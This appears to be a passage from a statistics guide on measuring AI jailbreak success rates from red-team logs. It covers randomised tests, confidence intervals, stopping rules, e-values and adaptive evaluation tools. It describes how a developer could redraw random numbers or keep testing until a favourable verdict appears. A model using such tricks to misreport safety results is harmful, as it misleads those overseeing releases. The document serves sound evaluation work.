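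A randomised test avoids this problem. After a clean log, the tester draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and rejects if it is at most 0.05/0.122 = 0.41. After any other log, the tester does not reject. If the true rate is 10%, the probability of wrongly rejecting is 0.122 × (0.05/0.122), or exactly 5%. If the true rate is 1%, a clean log has probability 0.82, and the tester correctly rejects 34% of the time.

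Geyer (2026), in *Design of the Fuzzy Rank Tests Package*, defines randomised tests in general by a critical function φ(x, α, θ). This is the probability that the test, given data x, rejects at level α the hypothesis that the unknown quantity equals θ. In a plain test, φ is always 0 or 1. Fisher's randomisation test has a similar name but is a different method, in which the random step is the experimenter's assignment of treatments.

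Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson looked for the test with the most power, meaning the highest probability of rejecting a false hypothesis, among all tests with an error rate of at most α. Their test rejects the hypothesis when the data are sufficiently more probable under the rival hypothesis. With continuous measurements, the tester can usually place the cut-off so that the error rate is exactly 5%. With 20 attempts, the possible cut-offs give error rates of 0%, 12.2%, 39.2% and so on, so the tester can reach 5% only by rejecting part of the time when the result falls exactly on the cut-off. For this reason, the optimal tests for binomial data are randomised, as Geyer and Meeden (2005) point out in *Fuzzy and Randomized Confidence Intervals and P-Values*.

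A 5% test that has some power without a random draw behaves strangely. It must reject a 10% rate after certain logs that contain a jailbreak, but never after a clean log. At that rate, a clean log is too probable to fit within the 5% allowance. A log whose only harmful answer comes at, say, the seventh attempt has a probability of just 1.4%, so three logs of this kind would fit.

The draw matters less in larger tests. The release rule from the previous section, at most four successes in 100, has an error rate of 2.4% at a true rate of 10%. To bring this up to the full 5%, the tester would also reject with probability 0.78 after exactly five successes, which a model with a 10% rate produces only 3.4% of the time. Koning (2026), in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, argues that the decisive practical point against randomised tests is that they offer almost no advantage in classical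 problems. Small tests of fairly safe models are an exception, because clean logs are common there and, in the example with 20 attempts, every clean log requires a draw.

The same device gives a randomised p-value. Gurevich and Vovk (2017), in *Test statistics and p-values*, order results by the data and use the added number to break ties. If v is the added number, the p-value is the probability of a count lower than the one observed, plus v times the probability of the observed count. If the tested rate is still 10%, 20 attempts with no successes give a p-value of 0.122v, which lies between 0 and 0.122. Three successes in 100 attempts give a p-value between 0.002 and 0.008, so v cannot change the result of the test at the 5% level.

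### Stevens's interval

In 1950 W. L. Stevens used an added random number to build a confidence interval for a binomial rate. *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability* (Kabaila, 2013) describes the construction, which works as follows for three successes in 100.

1. Draw a number v between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and add it to the count. If v is 0.3, the total is 3.3.
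2. For the upper limit, find the rate at which a total of 3.3 or less would have a probability of 2.5%. Such a total comes from any count below three, or from a count of three with v at most 0.3. The equation is therefore P(Y < 3) + 0.3 × P(Y = 3) = 0.025, where Y is the count, and the solution is 7.6%.
3. For the lower limit, find the rate at which a total of 3.3 or more would have a probability of 2.5%. The equation is P(Y > 3) + 0.7 × P(Y = 3) = 0.025, and the solution is 0.7%.

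The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data is 0.6% to 8.5%. It uses all of P(Y = 3) in both equations, while Stevens's interval uses a share v in one and 1 − v in the other. With a smaller share, the probability falls to 2.5% at a rate closer to the observed 3%, so Stevens's interval lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval for every v. The two intervals share one limit when v is 0 or 1, and otherwise share neither.

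Stevens's interval also has exact coverage. The total can take any value between 0 and 101, not just whole numbers, so each limit falls on the wrong side of the true rate exactly 2.5% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses only the whole-number count, so its coverage is usually above 95%. With 20 attempts and a true rate of 10%, its coverage is 98.9%.

Kabaila, drawing on a textbook by Casella and Berger, explains that adding noise can improve an interval because the losses used to judge intervals and tests are usually not convex. Under a convex loss such as squared error, averaging over the random number does at least as well as using a single draw, so the noise cannot help. But an interval either contains the true rate or does not, and choosing randomly between two interval methods can achieve a coverage that neither has alone.

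If a model never gives a harmful answer, every log is clean, but an interval with exactly 95% coverage must still miss the true rate of zero one time in 20. Stevens's interval misses it in two ways. If v is below 0.025 after a clean log, no rate satisfies the condition for the upper limit, so the interval is empty. If v is above 0.975, the lower limit is above zero, so the tester would have to exclude a rate of zero without having seen any harmful answers.

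The added random number, v, can also move the limits a long way in small tests. *On split sample and randomized confidence intervals for binomial proportions* (Thulin, 2014) reports that with two successes in 10 trials, the upper limit of Stevens's interval varies by 11 percentage points depending on v, or 23% of the interval's average length. With 40 successes in 200 trials, it varies by half a percentage point, or 4.5% of the average length. If none of 20 attempts succeeds, the upper limit is 6.7% when v is 0.1 and 16.4% when v is 0.9, which a reader would take as quite different findings about the model.

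### Identical logs, opposite verdicts

Kabaila gives three objections to using such intervals in practice, and all three also apply to randomised tests. The most obvious is that two people who apply the same method to the same data will get different results. If two laboratories each have a clean log of 20 attempts and run the randomised test, they will reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time.

Kabaila considers a public registry, in which a reputable organisation would issue each project with one genuinely random number and keep a permanent list of projects and their numbers. This would prevent cheating. Without it, a developer with a clean log could keep drawing numbers until the test rejected the 10% rate, and five draws would be enough 93% of the time. But even with a registry, two honest laboratories could disagree. Publishing the seed has the same limitation, because another seed might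 have led to the opposite verdict.

Kabaila also objects that the added number is unrelated to the problem. The statisticians David Cox and David Hinkley called this kind of randomisation "a mathematical artifice". Kabaila shows that the number does not have to be random. Testers can take v from a fixed, repeating list such as 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and with a small adjustment for the lower limit, the intervals still achieve at least their stated coverage over a long series of experiments. This long-run guarantee is essentially the same as with random numbers, but few people would accept an interval that was narrower because their experiment was 37th on the list. This suggests that the guarantee applies to the series of reports and has little to do with the evidence in any one of them.

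Kabaila adds a third objection to the two familiar ones, based on the conditionality principle. The added number, v, is an ancillary statistic, and the tester knows its value. If v is 0.41 or less, the tester in the example will reject after any clean log, so the error rate when the true rate is 10% is 12.2%. If v is above 0.41, the tester will never reject, so the error rate is zero. The advertised 5% is a weighted average of these two error rates, like the average over a precise and a crude instrument in Cox's example. Conditioning on v leaves only the count for inference, which gives the plain interval again.

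Frequentists who reject conditionality can resist this argument, but they still have to explain why the two laboratories disagree. For likelihoodists and Bayesians, 20 attempts with no successful jailbreak favour a rate of 3% over 10% by a factor of 4.5, whichever random number the tester draws.

### Taking the number from the log

In 1987 Edward Korn proposed computing the added number from the data. Given the number of successes, every order in which they could occur is equally likely, so the order can replace the random number. Korn used the p-value from a rank test of whether successes tend to come early in the log, but Kabaila notes that any fixed numbering of the possible orders would work.

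Thulin describes one such numbering, which reads each log's zeros and ones as the digits of a binary fraction and sorts the logs by the size of that fraction. The log from the previous section, with harmful answers at trials 12, 40 and 77 of 100, comes 111,530th among the 161,700 possible orders, which gives v = 0.69 and an upper limit of 8.2%. Anyone who applies the same rule to the same log gets the same interval. Kabaila shows that Korn's interval, with a suitable lower limit, still does better than Clopper–Pearson, and that its coverage is close to exact unless the number of possible orders is very small.

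But a tester who reads this log from the last trial to the first gets v = 0.44 and an upper limit of 7.9%. Thulin warns about this dependence on the reading direction, and considers it neither reasonable nor desirable for the order of the trials to affect the conclusion in most binomial experiments. Dependence on the order also conflicts with the sufficiency principle.

Kabaila applies two objections by the statistician Stephen Senn to Korn's interval. First, Senn holds that a method should rank results with the same count only if they can be meaningfully compared, and here they can't. Second, shuffling the trials by any fixed rule before computing v gives another interval with equally good theoretical properties. Testers would agree on an interval only if they all adopted the same convention, which Kabaila thinks unrealistic. Senn (2007), in *Drawbacks to noninteger scoring for ordered categorical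 data*, similarly judged that trend tests refined with noninteger scores are usually inferior to simpler ones, despite their greater power.

These objections seem right. If the order did carry information, perhaps because the model became easier to jailbreak as a session went on, the tester should include that effect in the statistical model instead of using the order to break ties. Korn's method also doesn't help when the log has no jailbreaks, which is where a safety tester would most want it to. Such a log has only one possible order, so the order can't supply the added number, and the interval is the same as Clopper–Pearson.

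A later split-sample method by Decrouez and Hall divides the log into two unequal parts and averages their success rates. For 20 trials, this average has 119 possible values, compared with 21 for the success count, which smooths the coverage somewhat. Korn's approach yields more than a million possible values. In Thulin's comparison, the split-sample interval performed worst among the intervals that take their randomness from the data.

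### Where a long series of tests changes the case

Egon Pearson predicted that randomised procedures would "not meet with strong objection". One argument for them is that testers already accept random numbers when choosing which prompts to run, so they should also accept one at the end. But choosing prompts at random protects the test against a biased selection, and drawing a random number after the last answer does not protect it against anything.

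The case for randomised p-values is stronger when someone runs the same test many times. Suppose a developer tries 100 attack methods on a model, with 20 attempts each. Common procedures for multiple tests assume that when a hypothesis is true, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Ordinary p-values computed from counts don't meet this assumption. With 20 attempts, the p-value for a 10% rate can never be below 0.122, so these procedures reject too rarely, or in this case never. Randomised p-values do have the assumed distribution when the rate is exactly 10%, and they restore the lost power.

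Over many tests, luck in the draws also tends to average out. If all 100 logs are clean, the randomised 5% test will reject for about 41 methods, give or take five. The developer can predict the total fairly well, and over a long series of tests the error rate will be as intended. That may be enough when the overall rate of false alarms is what matters, as it is for the factory in the previous section. But a user asking about one particular attack learns nothing from whether it was among the 41, since all 100 logs were the same.

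### Reporting the probability without the draw

Several statisticians have tried to keep the theoretical benefits of randomised tests without the random draw. Geyer and Meeden propose a fuzzy p-value, which is the whole distribution from which the randomised p-value would be drawn. For 20 attempts with no successes, the tester would report a p-value spread evenly from 0 to 0.122. In *Comment*, a reply to that proposal, Agresti and Gottard (2005) favour the mid-P approach, which in effect fixes v at one half. The p-value for the 20 attempts becomes 0.061, and the interval for three successes in 100 attempts is 0.8% to 7.9%. They consider this a sensible compromise that scientists will find easier to understand, though it gives up the guarantee that coverage is at least 95%.

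Koning suggests reporting the rejection probability as the evidence. After a clean log of 20 attempts, both laboratories would report 0.41 without drawing a random number. This is at least as informative as a randomised verdict, because anyone who wants a verdict can still draw a random number and compare it with 0.41.

Dividing the rejection probability by the level of the test gives an e-value, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Here the e-value is 0.41/0.05 = 8.2 after a clean log and 0 after any other. At a rate of 10%, its average is 0.122 × 8.2, which is exactly 1 before rounding. Koning interprets an e-value of e as a rejection at level 1/e, and 1/8.2 is 0.122. So in this example, the method gives the ordinary p-value for a clean log. The random draw simply turned a result at the 12.2% level into a rejection at the 5% level with probability 0.41.

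Koning also describes a method, from later work with van Meer, that uses the 0.41 as the significance level for a second test on fresh data. The two tests together still have an error rate of at most 5%. In the example, if the tester made nine more attempts and the rate were 10%, all nine would be clean with probability 0.39. This is below 0.41, so nine more clean attempts would justify rejecting at the original 5% level. The total of 29 clean attempts is also the smallest number with which a plain 5% test could have rejected (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). The usual randomised test corresponds to running the second test on data that contain no information.

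Under this version of the e-value, a log with one jailbreak in 20 is no evidence against the 10% rate, because the e-value comes from a test designed only to reject at the 5% level. Koning argues that testers should choose the e-value according to how much they value different strengths of evidence. If they value it on a logarithmic scale, and the rival hypothesis is a rate of 3%, the best e-value is the likelihood ratio, which is 4.5 after no jailbreaks, 1.2 after one and 0.35 after two. Likelihoodists would recognise these numbers but would not justify them by averaging over results that did not occur. E-values are also useful in tests that can stop at any time.

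None of these reports determines whether a company should release the model. A company that needs a yes-or-no rule can accept a 12.2% error rate or run nine more attempts, and either choice is easier to defend than deciding by a random draw.

### Random numbers that only carry out a calculation

Thulin argues that more computing time removes almost all of the effect of the random numbers in bootstrap intervals, simulated p-values and Bayesian computation, whereas only more trials can reduce it in a randomised interval for a count. This is a reply to defenders of randomised intervals, who sometimes point out that statisticians routinely use random numbers in those other methods.

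Simulation is useful when an exact calculation would take too long. Agresti and Gottard (2006) cite a five-by-six table of counts for which an exact test has to consider 1.6 billion tables with the same row and column totals. Simulation approximates the exact p-value, which is a fixed number.

The clean log of 20 attempts illustrates the difference. A tester who did not know the formula could simulate many sets of 20 attempts at a 10% rate and count the share that came out clean. The answer would typically be within about one percentage point of 12.2% with 1,000 simulated sets, and within about 0.03 points with a million. Testers who used different seeds would therefore agree more closely as they simulated more sets. Repeating the draw in the randomised test would not make the verdicts converge in this way. The share of rejections would settle at 41%, which is the number Koning would have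 reported in the first place.

Using too few simulations can still change a test's verdict. After 29 clean attempts, the exact p-value for a 10% rate is 0.047, just under the 5% limit. An estimate from 1,000 simulated sets would be above the limit about three times in ten, so the verdict could depend on the seed. With a million sets, this would almost never happen. A tester can check for the problem by rerunning the analysis with another seed, and fix it by running more simulations.

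However, agreement between seeds does not show that the method is sound. If a model refuses all 20 attempts in a test, every bootstrap resample also contains 20 refusals, so a simple bootstrap interval is 0% to 0% whatever the seed or number of resamples. But a model with a 10% jailbreak success rate would also refuse all 20 attempts about one time in eight.

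## Stopping at the first successful jailbreak

Testers who attack a prompt repeatedly often stop at the first success, because the prompt then counts as broken and further attempts cost money. The number of attempts therefore depends on the model's answers, so two testers with different plans can end up with the same log. Statisticians disagree about whether the rule for ending data collection, called the stopping rule, should affect the conclusion.

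### One log, two plans

Suppose a tester attacks one prompt and gets 19 refusals, then a harmful answer on attempt 20. The attempts are independent, and each succeeds with the same probability p. The tester wants to know whether this result rules out a success rate of 20% or more.

If the tester planned 20 attempts from the start, the results at least as extreme as this one are zero successes and one success. At a rate of exactly 20%, the p-value is their total probability, 0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ = 0.069. If the tester planned to stop at the first success, a result is at least as extreme if that success comes at attempt 20 or later. That requires 19 straight refusals, so the p-value is 0.8¹⁹ = 0.014. At the 5% level, the tester can reject a rate of 20% or more only under the second plan. The 95% confidence interval is 0.1% to 24.9% if the tester planned 20 attempts and 0.1% to 17.6% if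 the tester planned to stop at the first success.

The entire difference between the two p-values comes from sequences of results that did not occur. Both p-values include the 0.0115 probability of 20 straight refusals. If the tester fixed the number of attempts at 20 in advance, a single success could have come at any of the 20 positions, and each of those orders has a probability of 0.0029. A tester who stops at the first success could have produced only the order in which the success comes last.

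Statisticians call the fixed plan binomial sampling, and they call stopping after a set number of successes, here one, negative binomial sampling. The likelihood functions are 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ and p(1 − p)¹⁹ respectively. They differ only by the constant factor 20, so the following results are the same under either plan. The likelihood peaks at 5%, and a likelihoodist concludes that the data favour a rate of 5% over 20% by a factor of 6.5. A Bayesian with a uniform prior finds a 5.8% probability that the rate is 20% or more.

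Stopping at the first success changes which estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repetitions equals the true rate. If the tester fixes 20 attempts in advance and one succeeds, the unbiased estimate is 1/20, or 5%. If the tester instead stops at the first success, the only unbiased estimate is 100% when the first attempt succeeds and 0% otherwise. After 19 refusals and a jailbreak, the tester would report a rate of 0% even though the prompt had produced a harmful answer. Dividing one by the number of attempts avoids this problem but gives a badly biased estimate, which averages 40% when the true rate is 20%.

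Berger and Wolpert discuss a milder case, in which the experimenter stops after one trial if it succeeds and otherwise runs a second. On average, the observed success rate then exceeds the true rate θ by θ(1 − θ)/2, which is eight percentage points when θ is 20%. This does not trouble them, because they consider bias a suspect criterion. For a single prompt, the estimate of zero supports their view, but bias becomes a more useful criterion when a test covers many prompts.

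### The case for ignoring the stopping rule

The stopping rule drops out of the likelihood for the same reason as a random draw of prompts. Wolpert, in *Statistical Inference*, a set of lecture notes, writes the rule as a probability τⱼ of stopping after j observations, which may depend on everything observed so far. The probability of observing x₁ to xₘ and then stopping is

(1 − τ₀)(1 − τ₁) … (1 − τₘ₋₁) × τₘ × f(x₁ | θ) × … × f(xₘ | θ).

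The factors with τ depend on the data but not on θ, so they cancel in a comparison of two values of θ. The likelihood principle therefore implies what Berger and Wolpert call the Stopping Rule Principle, that the evidence in the final data does not depend on the stopping rule.

As with the choice of sample size, this holds only if the decision to stop carries no information about θ beyond what is in the data. The condition fails if a tester stops because a colleague has just broken the same prompt in a separate, unlogged run, since the decision then reflects a jailbreak that is missing from the data.

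George Barnard proposed the principle in the 1940s because he did not want an experimenter's intentions to affect the conclusions. Berger and Wolpert illustrate the worry with a scientist whose 100 observations have an average 2.0 standard errors from the hypothesised value. This is significant at the 5% level, where the cut-off is 1.96. But if the scientist would have collected another 100 observations after a disappointing result, the cut-off for both looks rises to 2.18, and the result is no longer significant. If the scientist then collects the second batch and the average of all 200 is 2.1 standard errors away, that is not significant either, although it would have been without the look halfway through.

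A frequentist can answer that these plans are more than private thoughts because they determine how often the method misleads. Wolpert calculates that using the 1.96 cut-off at both looks raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 8%. In an automated jailbreak test, the plan is also usually visible, since the code contains the loop that ends at the first success. This answer works less well when a run ends because the budget ran out or the server failed, since the frequentist then has to guess what the tester would have done otherwise.

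Berger and Wolpert also argue against the frequentist using a frequentist standard, average squared error. Suppose a tester tosses a coin to choose between the two plans, then reports the unbiased estimate for the chosen plan. If the log shows 19 refusals and a final success, the tester reports 5% or 0%, depending on the plan. That log is equally probable under both plans, so reporting the midpoint, 2.5%, in both cases gives a lower average squared error whatever the true rate is. The original pair of estimates is therefore inadmissible in the technical sense. The argument is correct, but the error is lower only when averaged over the coin toss, and a frequentist who accepts conditionality has already agreed to disregard that average.

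### Sampling to a desired conclusion

The most serious objection to the principle is that it lets a tester keep going until the data support a chosen conclusion. Suppose a developer wants to show that a jailbreak rate is below 20%. After every attempt, the developer calculates the p-value as if the number of attempts had been fixed, and stops when it falls below 0.05. If the true rate is exactly 20%, the developer has a 4.4% chance of stopping by attempt 14 and about a 12% chance by attempt 50. With unlimited attempts, the developer is certain to reach a p-value below 0.05 eventually, though it could take a very long time.

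The effect can be larger in other designs. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a study that compared two groups with no real difference between them. Checking the data 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced a false positive in 37.6% of the simulated studies.

Likelihoodists use likelihood ratios instead of p-values. If the tester names both rates in advance, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 in favor of the wrong one is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. But if the tester compares the 20% rate with whichever rate fits the data best at the time, the ratio will eventually pass 20 even when 20% is the true rate.

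A similar objection applies to Bayesian analysis. Suppose the developer starts with a uniform prior on the jailbreak rate and stops testing once the posterior probability that the rate is at least 20% falls below 5%. If the true rate is exactly 20%, the developer will eventually reach that threshold. Bayesians can reply that this is not a serious mistake, since the true rate is right on the boundary. If the true rate is 30%, the chance of ever reaching the threshold is only about 1.5%.

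Berger and Wolpert discuss the best-known example, in which an experimenter samples until the average is a chosen number of standard errors from zero. A Bayesian with a flat prior then reports a 95% interval that never contains zero, even if zero is the true value. They answer that a flat prior is appropriate only if zero is no more plausible than any nearby value. A Bayesian who thinks the true value may well be exactly zero should give zero a positive prior probability. After a long run, zero can then remain quite plausible even when the average is three standard errors away. The stopping rule may itself be a reason to adopt such a prior, if it suggests the experimenter thinks zero might be the true value.

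This reply depends heavily on whether anyone believes the prior. Bayesian conclusions are calibrated under any stopping rule if the true rates follow the prior. For example, among tests that stop with a 5% posterior probability that the rate is at least 20%, the rate is that high in 5% of them. A uniform prior assumes that half of all prompts have a success rate above 50%. A developer testing prompts that a model nearly always refuses learns little about its own tests from an average over that imagined population.

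*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) shows, in theory and simulations, that a strong form of calibration fails under optional stopping (letting the data decide when to stop) for nearly all the default priors that many Bayesians use for convenience. The exception is a special type of prior on certain nuisance parameters, which are unknowns the model needs but the analyst is not trying to learn about. Most models contain other unknowns too, so the paper concludes that optional stopping is usually a problem for Bayesians who use such priors. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves calibration results that hold at any stopping time, but only if the prior does not depend on the stopping rule.

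The Jeffreys prior breaks that condition. In the 20-attempt example, it gives a 3.2% probability that the rate is at least 20% under the fixed plan and 1.3% under the plan to stop at the first success. Wolpert finds the same kind of disagreement for seven successes and three failures.

### When prompts differ

If a test uses many prompts instead of one, and the analysis assumes that all the prompts share the same jailbreak rate, the stopping rule can badly distort the result for Bayesians and likelihoodists as well as for frequentists.

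Suppose a tester has 100 prompts and tries each one until it succeeds or reaches 10 attempts. The model always refuses 50 of the prompts and always complies with the other 50. The first group takes 500 attempts and produces no successes. The second group takes 50 attempts and produces 50 successes. Dividing total successes by total attempts gives 50/550, or 1/11, but the mean one-shot rate is 1/2.

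If the tester had made 10 attempts on every prompt, the same calculation would have given 500/1,000, which is correct. Stopping early removes attempts only from the vulnerable prompts, so the resistant ones account for most of the total.

A Bayesian who assumes one common rate and starts with a uniform prior would report a 95% credible interval of about 7% to 12%, far from the true 50%. The mistake is the assumption of a common rate, not the Stopping Rule Principle, although the stopping rule makes the resulting error so large. With a separate rate for each prompt, the likelihood function peaks at 0 for each resistant prompt and at 1 for each vulnerable one, and the average is 1/2 whether or not the tester stopped early.

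Switching to a different simple average does not always help. The table compares three summaries of such a test in two populations. It shows the value each summary approaches as the number of prompts grows, with at most 10 attempts per prompt.

| Quantity | Half always refuse, half always comply | Every prompt succeeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| True mean one-shot rate | 50% | 20% |
| All successes divided by all attempts | 9% | 20% |
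| Successes divided by attempts for each prompt, then averaged | 50% | 39% |
| Share of prompts broken at the first attempt | 50% | 20% |

Only the share of prompts broken at the first attempt is correct in both populations. It is the average of the unbiased estimate for each prompt, which is 100% if the first attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise. That estimate is close to useless for describing a single prompt, but averaging it over many prompts gives the mean one-shot rate without any assumption about how the prompts differ.

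Stopping at the first success ignores every later attempt. Those attempts contain information about how much the prompts differ, and they are needed for a best-of-K rate. A tester can use them in a model that gives each prompt its own rate. In any case, the log should include the order of the attempts and the limit on them. In the population where half the prompts always comply, every success comes at attempt one. From this pattern, the tester could tell that a single rate cannot be right, but the totals of 50 successes and 550 attempts do not show it.

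### Betting against the null hypothesis

Frequentists can also avoid having to know the stopping rule by using an anytime-valid test, whose error guarantee holds no matter when data collection ends. One way to build such a test is to bet against the hypothesis being tested.

Take the original question again, whether one prompt's success rate is 20% or more. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.1875 after each refusal and by 0.25 after each success, and rejects the hypothesis if the stake ever reaches 20. At a success rate of p, the average multiplier is

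(1 − p) × 1.1875 + p × 0.25 = 1.1875 − 0.9375p.

This average equals 1 when p is 20%, so the bet is fair. When p is higher, the average is below 1 (about 0.91 at 30%), and the tester loses money on average. If the hypothesis is true, no stopping rule can therefore give the tester an average final stake above 1. If the tester stops as soon as the stake reaches 20, and this happens with probability q, the average final stake is at least 20q. Since it cannot exceed 1, q is at most 5%. This result is called Ville's inequality.

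If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 1.14, and the stake tends to grow. After 18 straight refusals it reaches 22.0, passing 20 for the first time. A tester who had fixed the number of attempts in advance could have rejected the null hypothesis after 14 straight refusals, so being free to stop at any time requires four more. Each success cuts the stake to a quarter, which takes about eight refusals to make up.

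The multipliers are likelihood ratios. A refusal has probability 0.95 at a rate of 5% and 0.80 at a rate of 20%, so its multiplier is 0.95/0.80, or 1.1875. The multiplier for a success is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. The stake after 19 refusals and a success is therefore 6.5, the same number that the likelihoodist calculated. A tester who follows the betting rule rejects at attempt 18 and may stop before the jailbreak at attempt 20. If the tester continues, the rejection still stands under the frequentist guarantee, but the likelihoodist would say that the evidence has weakened from a factor of 26 to 6.5.

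The tester must choose the multipliers before seeing the answers they apply to. A bet built around a rate of 1% would bring the stake to 20 after only 15 refusals, but one success would cut it by 95%. A poor choice makes the test slow to reject a false hypothesis but does not raise the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

A running total of this kind is an e-process. Its final value is an e-value under any stopping rule, by the definition in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026). In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks at the data, an e-value procedure gave false positives in 2.2% of studies, compared with 37.6% for the unadjusted p-values.

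To get an interval, the tester runs a separate bet against every possible rate and keeps the rates whose stakes have not reached 20. The result is a series of intervals called a confidence sequence, and the probability that all of them contain the true rate is at least 95%. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to stop sampling answers to a single prompt once the whole interval lies above or below a chosen limit.

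An anytime-valid test still depends on its assumptions. In the test with 50 resistant and 50 vulnerable prompts, a careless tester might run the same bet over every attempt to test the hypothesis that the mean one-shot rate is at least 20%. The hypothesis is true, because the mean rate is 50%. But the 10 refusals from each resistant prompt multiply the stake by 5.6, while each vulnerable prompt multiplies it by only 0.25, so one prompt of each kind multiplies it by 1.4. If the tester keeps drawing prompts from a population with this mix, the stake is certain to pass 20 eventually, and the tester will reject a true hypothesis.

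The bet is fair or losing only if each attempt has at least a 20% chance of success, given everything in the log so far. It fails here because once the model has refused a resistant prompt, the next attempt at that prompt has no chance of success. Betting only on the first attempt at each randomly drawn prompt solves the problem. The average multiplier is then 0.72, so the stake tends to shrink, as it should.

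### Tools that stop early

Several recent tools stop a language model evaluation based on the results so far. Some guarantee the interval's coverage, while others guarantee only that the interval is narrow. Their published tests use capability benchmarks, classification tasks or synthetic data rather than jailbreak attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop, released in August 2026, uses a Bayesian stopping rule. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it repeatedly updates a statistical model in which each question has its own success rate, and stops when the credible interval for the average rate is narrower than a chosen width. It can also stop testing individual questions early, and it has a fallback rule for when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. Because the statistical model does not assume one common rate, it avoids the pooling error described above.

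Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, mostly with 200 questions and 10 repetitions of each, using 97% intervals and a target width of five percentage points. Each run continued to the end while the tool recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The savings were lower, at 59% to 84%, for yes-or-no scores, which jailbreak tests usually produce.

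The method assumes that the questions in a group are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that they appear in random order. The Institute's evaluation software can shuffle them but does not by default. Pilditch uses the Stopping Rule Principle to justify stopping early, but acknowledges that it strictly covers only the group-level analysis, because the prior for each individual question depends on the data.

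optstop is more cautious when successes are rare. If the estimated rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a five-point target becomes a one-point target. In a simulation with a rate of about 0.65%, a run without this safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, while a run with it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. However, the simulation applied the safeguard to estimates below 10%, not the default 1%, so the default settings might not have prevented the early stop at 2.7%. Testers also need to score harmful answers as 1 and refusals as 0. With the opposite scoring, a well-defended model would score near 100%, where the safeguard does not apply.

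The tool guarantees only the width of the interval. In simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% level contained the true average about 80% of the time, and never when the true rate was exactly 0% or 100%. Early stopping cannot explain this shortfall, because the simulations used fixed sample sizes. For numerical stability, the tool's model also keeps every question's rate between 0.25% and 99.75%, so its interval can never contain a true average rate below 0.25%. A developer therefore cannot use these intervals to show that harmful answers are rarer than 1 in 1,000.

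*CELEUS* (June 2026) does guarantee coverage at any stopping time. It starts with a fixed pool of questions and repeatedly chooses one to label, favouring those whose outcome is hard to predict. It predicts the other outcomes, for example with a smaller model, and uses the labels to correct those predictions. It divides each correction by the probability of choosing that question, which keeps the running estimate centred on the pool's true average. An e-process then turns these estimates into a confidence sequence.

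On three large text-classification and question-answering benchmarks, CELEUS reached an interval five points wide with 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard e-process method with uniform sampling. On the question-answering benchmark, it needed 3,242 labels from a pool of 115,700, while the standard method needed 8,144. In a separate simulation, CELEUS's intervals missed the true value 2.1% of the time, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. Intervals from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it 16.1% of the time because the method used the same data to group the questions and to calculate the interval.

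These savings would be harder to obtain in a jailbreak test. CELEUS's sampling rules use the target model's answers to the whole pool, so the method reduces how many answers must be judged but not how many must be generated. It also assumes that each question has one fixed outcome, which ignores the chance that a second attempt would go differently. To cover a wider population of prompts, it adds a margin to each side of the interval that depends on the size of the pool. For a pool of 1,000, this margin is 4.7 points, so the interval would be more than nine points wide even if the tester judged every answer. A five-point width would require a pool of more than 3,500 prompts. A tester who wants a conclusion only about the pool can leave the margin out.

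*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, July 2026) also constructs confidence sequences with guaranteed coverage. It builds on the adaptive method of Wu, Nair and Candès, whose intervals are valid only for a number of queries chosen in advance. Like that method, it uses earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will get right. Bad predictions widen its intervals but do not invalidate them. Each question has its own probability of success, and the method estimates the average of these probabilities.

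One study compared a betting method with one based on likelihood ratios, using synthetic data and stopping once the interval was between 5 and 15 points wide. The betting method performed better when the new model differed from the earlier ones. No rule for choosing questions was best in every setting, and uniform sampling was often competitive. A jailbreak tester with no comparable results from earlier models may therefore lose little by drawing prompts at random with equal probability and betting on the first attempt at each.

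## Whether the way prompts were sampled still matters

CELEUS, one of the adaptive tools in the previous section, divides each correction by the probability of choosing that question, so it still needs the selection probabilities after the answers are in. Under the likelihood principle, those probabilities are constants that cancel, and an analyst could delete them from the log. Survey statisticians argued about this conflict long before anyone tested a language model, and their examples also apply to pools of red-team prompts (harmful requests that testers write or collect to attack a model). To focus on the choice of prompts, this section assumes for now that a given prompt gets the same label, harmful or not, every time the tester runs it.

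### Two sources of probability

In design-based inference, the probabilities come from the random selection that the tester carried out. Every prompt in the pool has a fixed outcome, and chance decides only which outcomes the tester sees. If the tester draws n prompts at random from a pool of N whose rate is p, the sample's rate equals p on average over all possible draws, and its standard error is

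√((1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/n).

For 100 prompts from a pool of 1,000, this is at most 4.7 percentage points, whatever the prompts are like.

In model-based inference, the probabilities come from an assumed model of the outcomes. For example, an analyst might assume that all requests about weapons have the same chance of producing a harmful answer, then use the results on tested prompts to estimate that chance for untested ones. According to *Big Data and model-based survey sampling* (2020), the model is the only source of random variation in such an analysis if the sampling scheme is non-informative, which roughly means that the selection of prompts carries no extra information about their outcomes.

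*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) traces one of the two approaches to statisticians such as Arthur Bowley, who in 1926 described drawing a sample from a finite "universe" of persons or things. The other goes back to William Gosset, who wrote as "Student" and in 1908 assumed an indefinitely large population that "need not actually exist".

### The flat likelihood

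A design-based analyst can give a margin of error for the pool without modeling the prompts, but the likelihood function provides almost no information about the pool without such a model.

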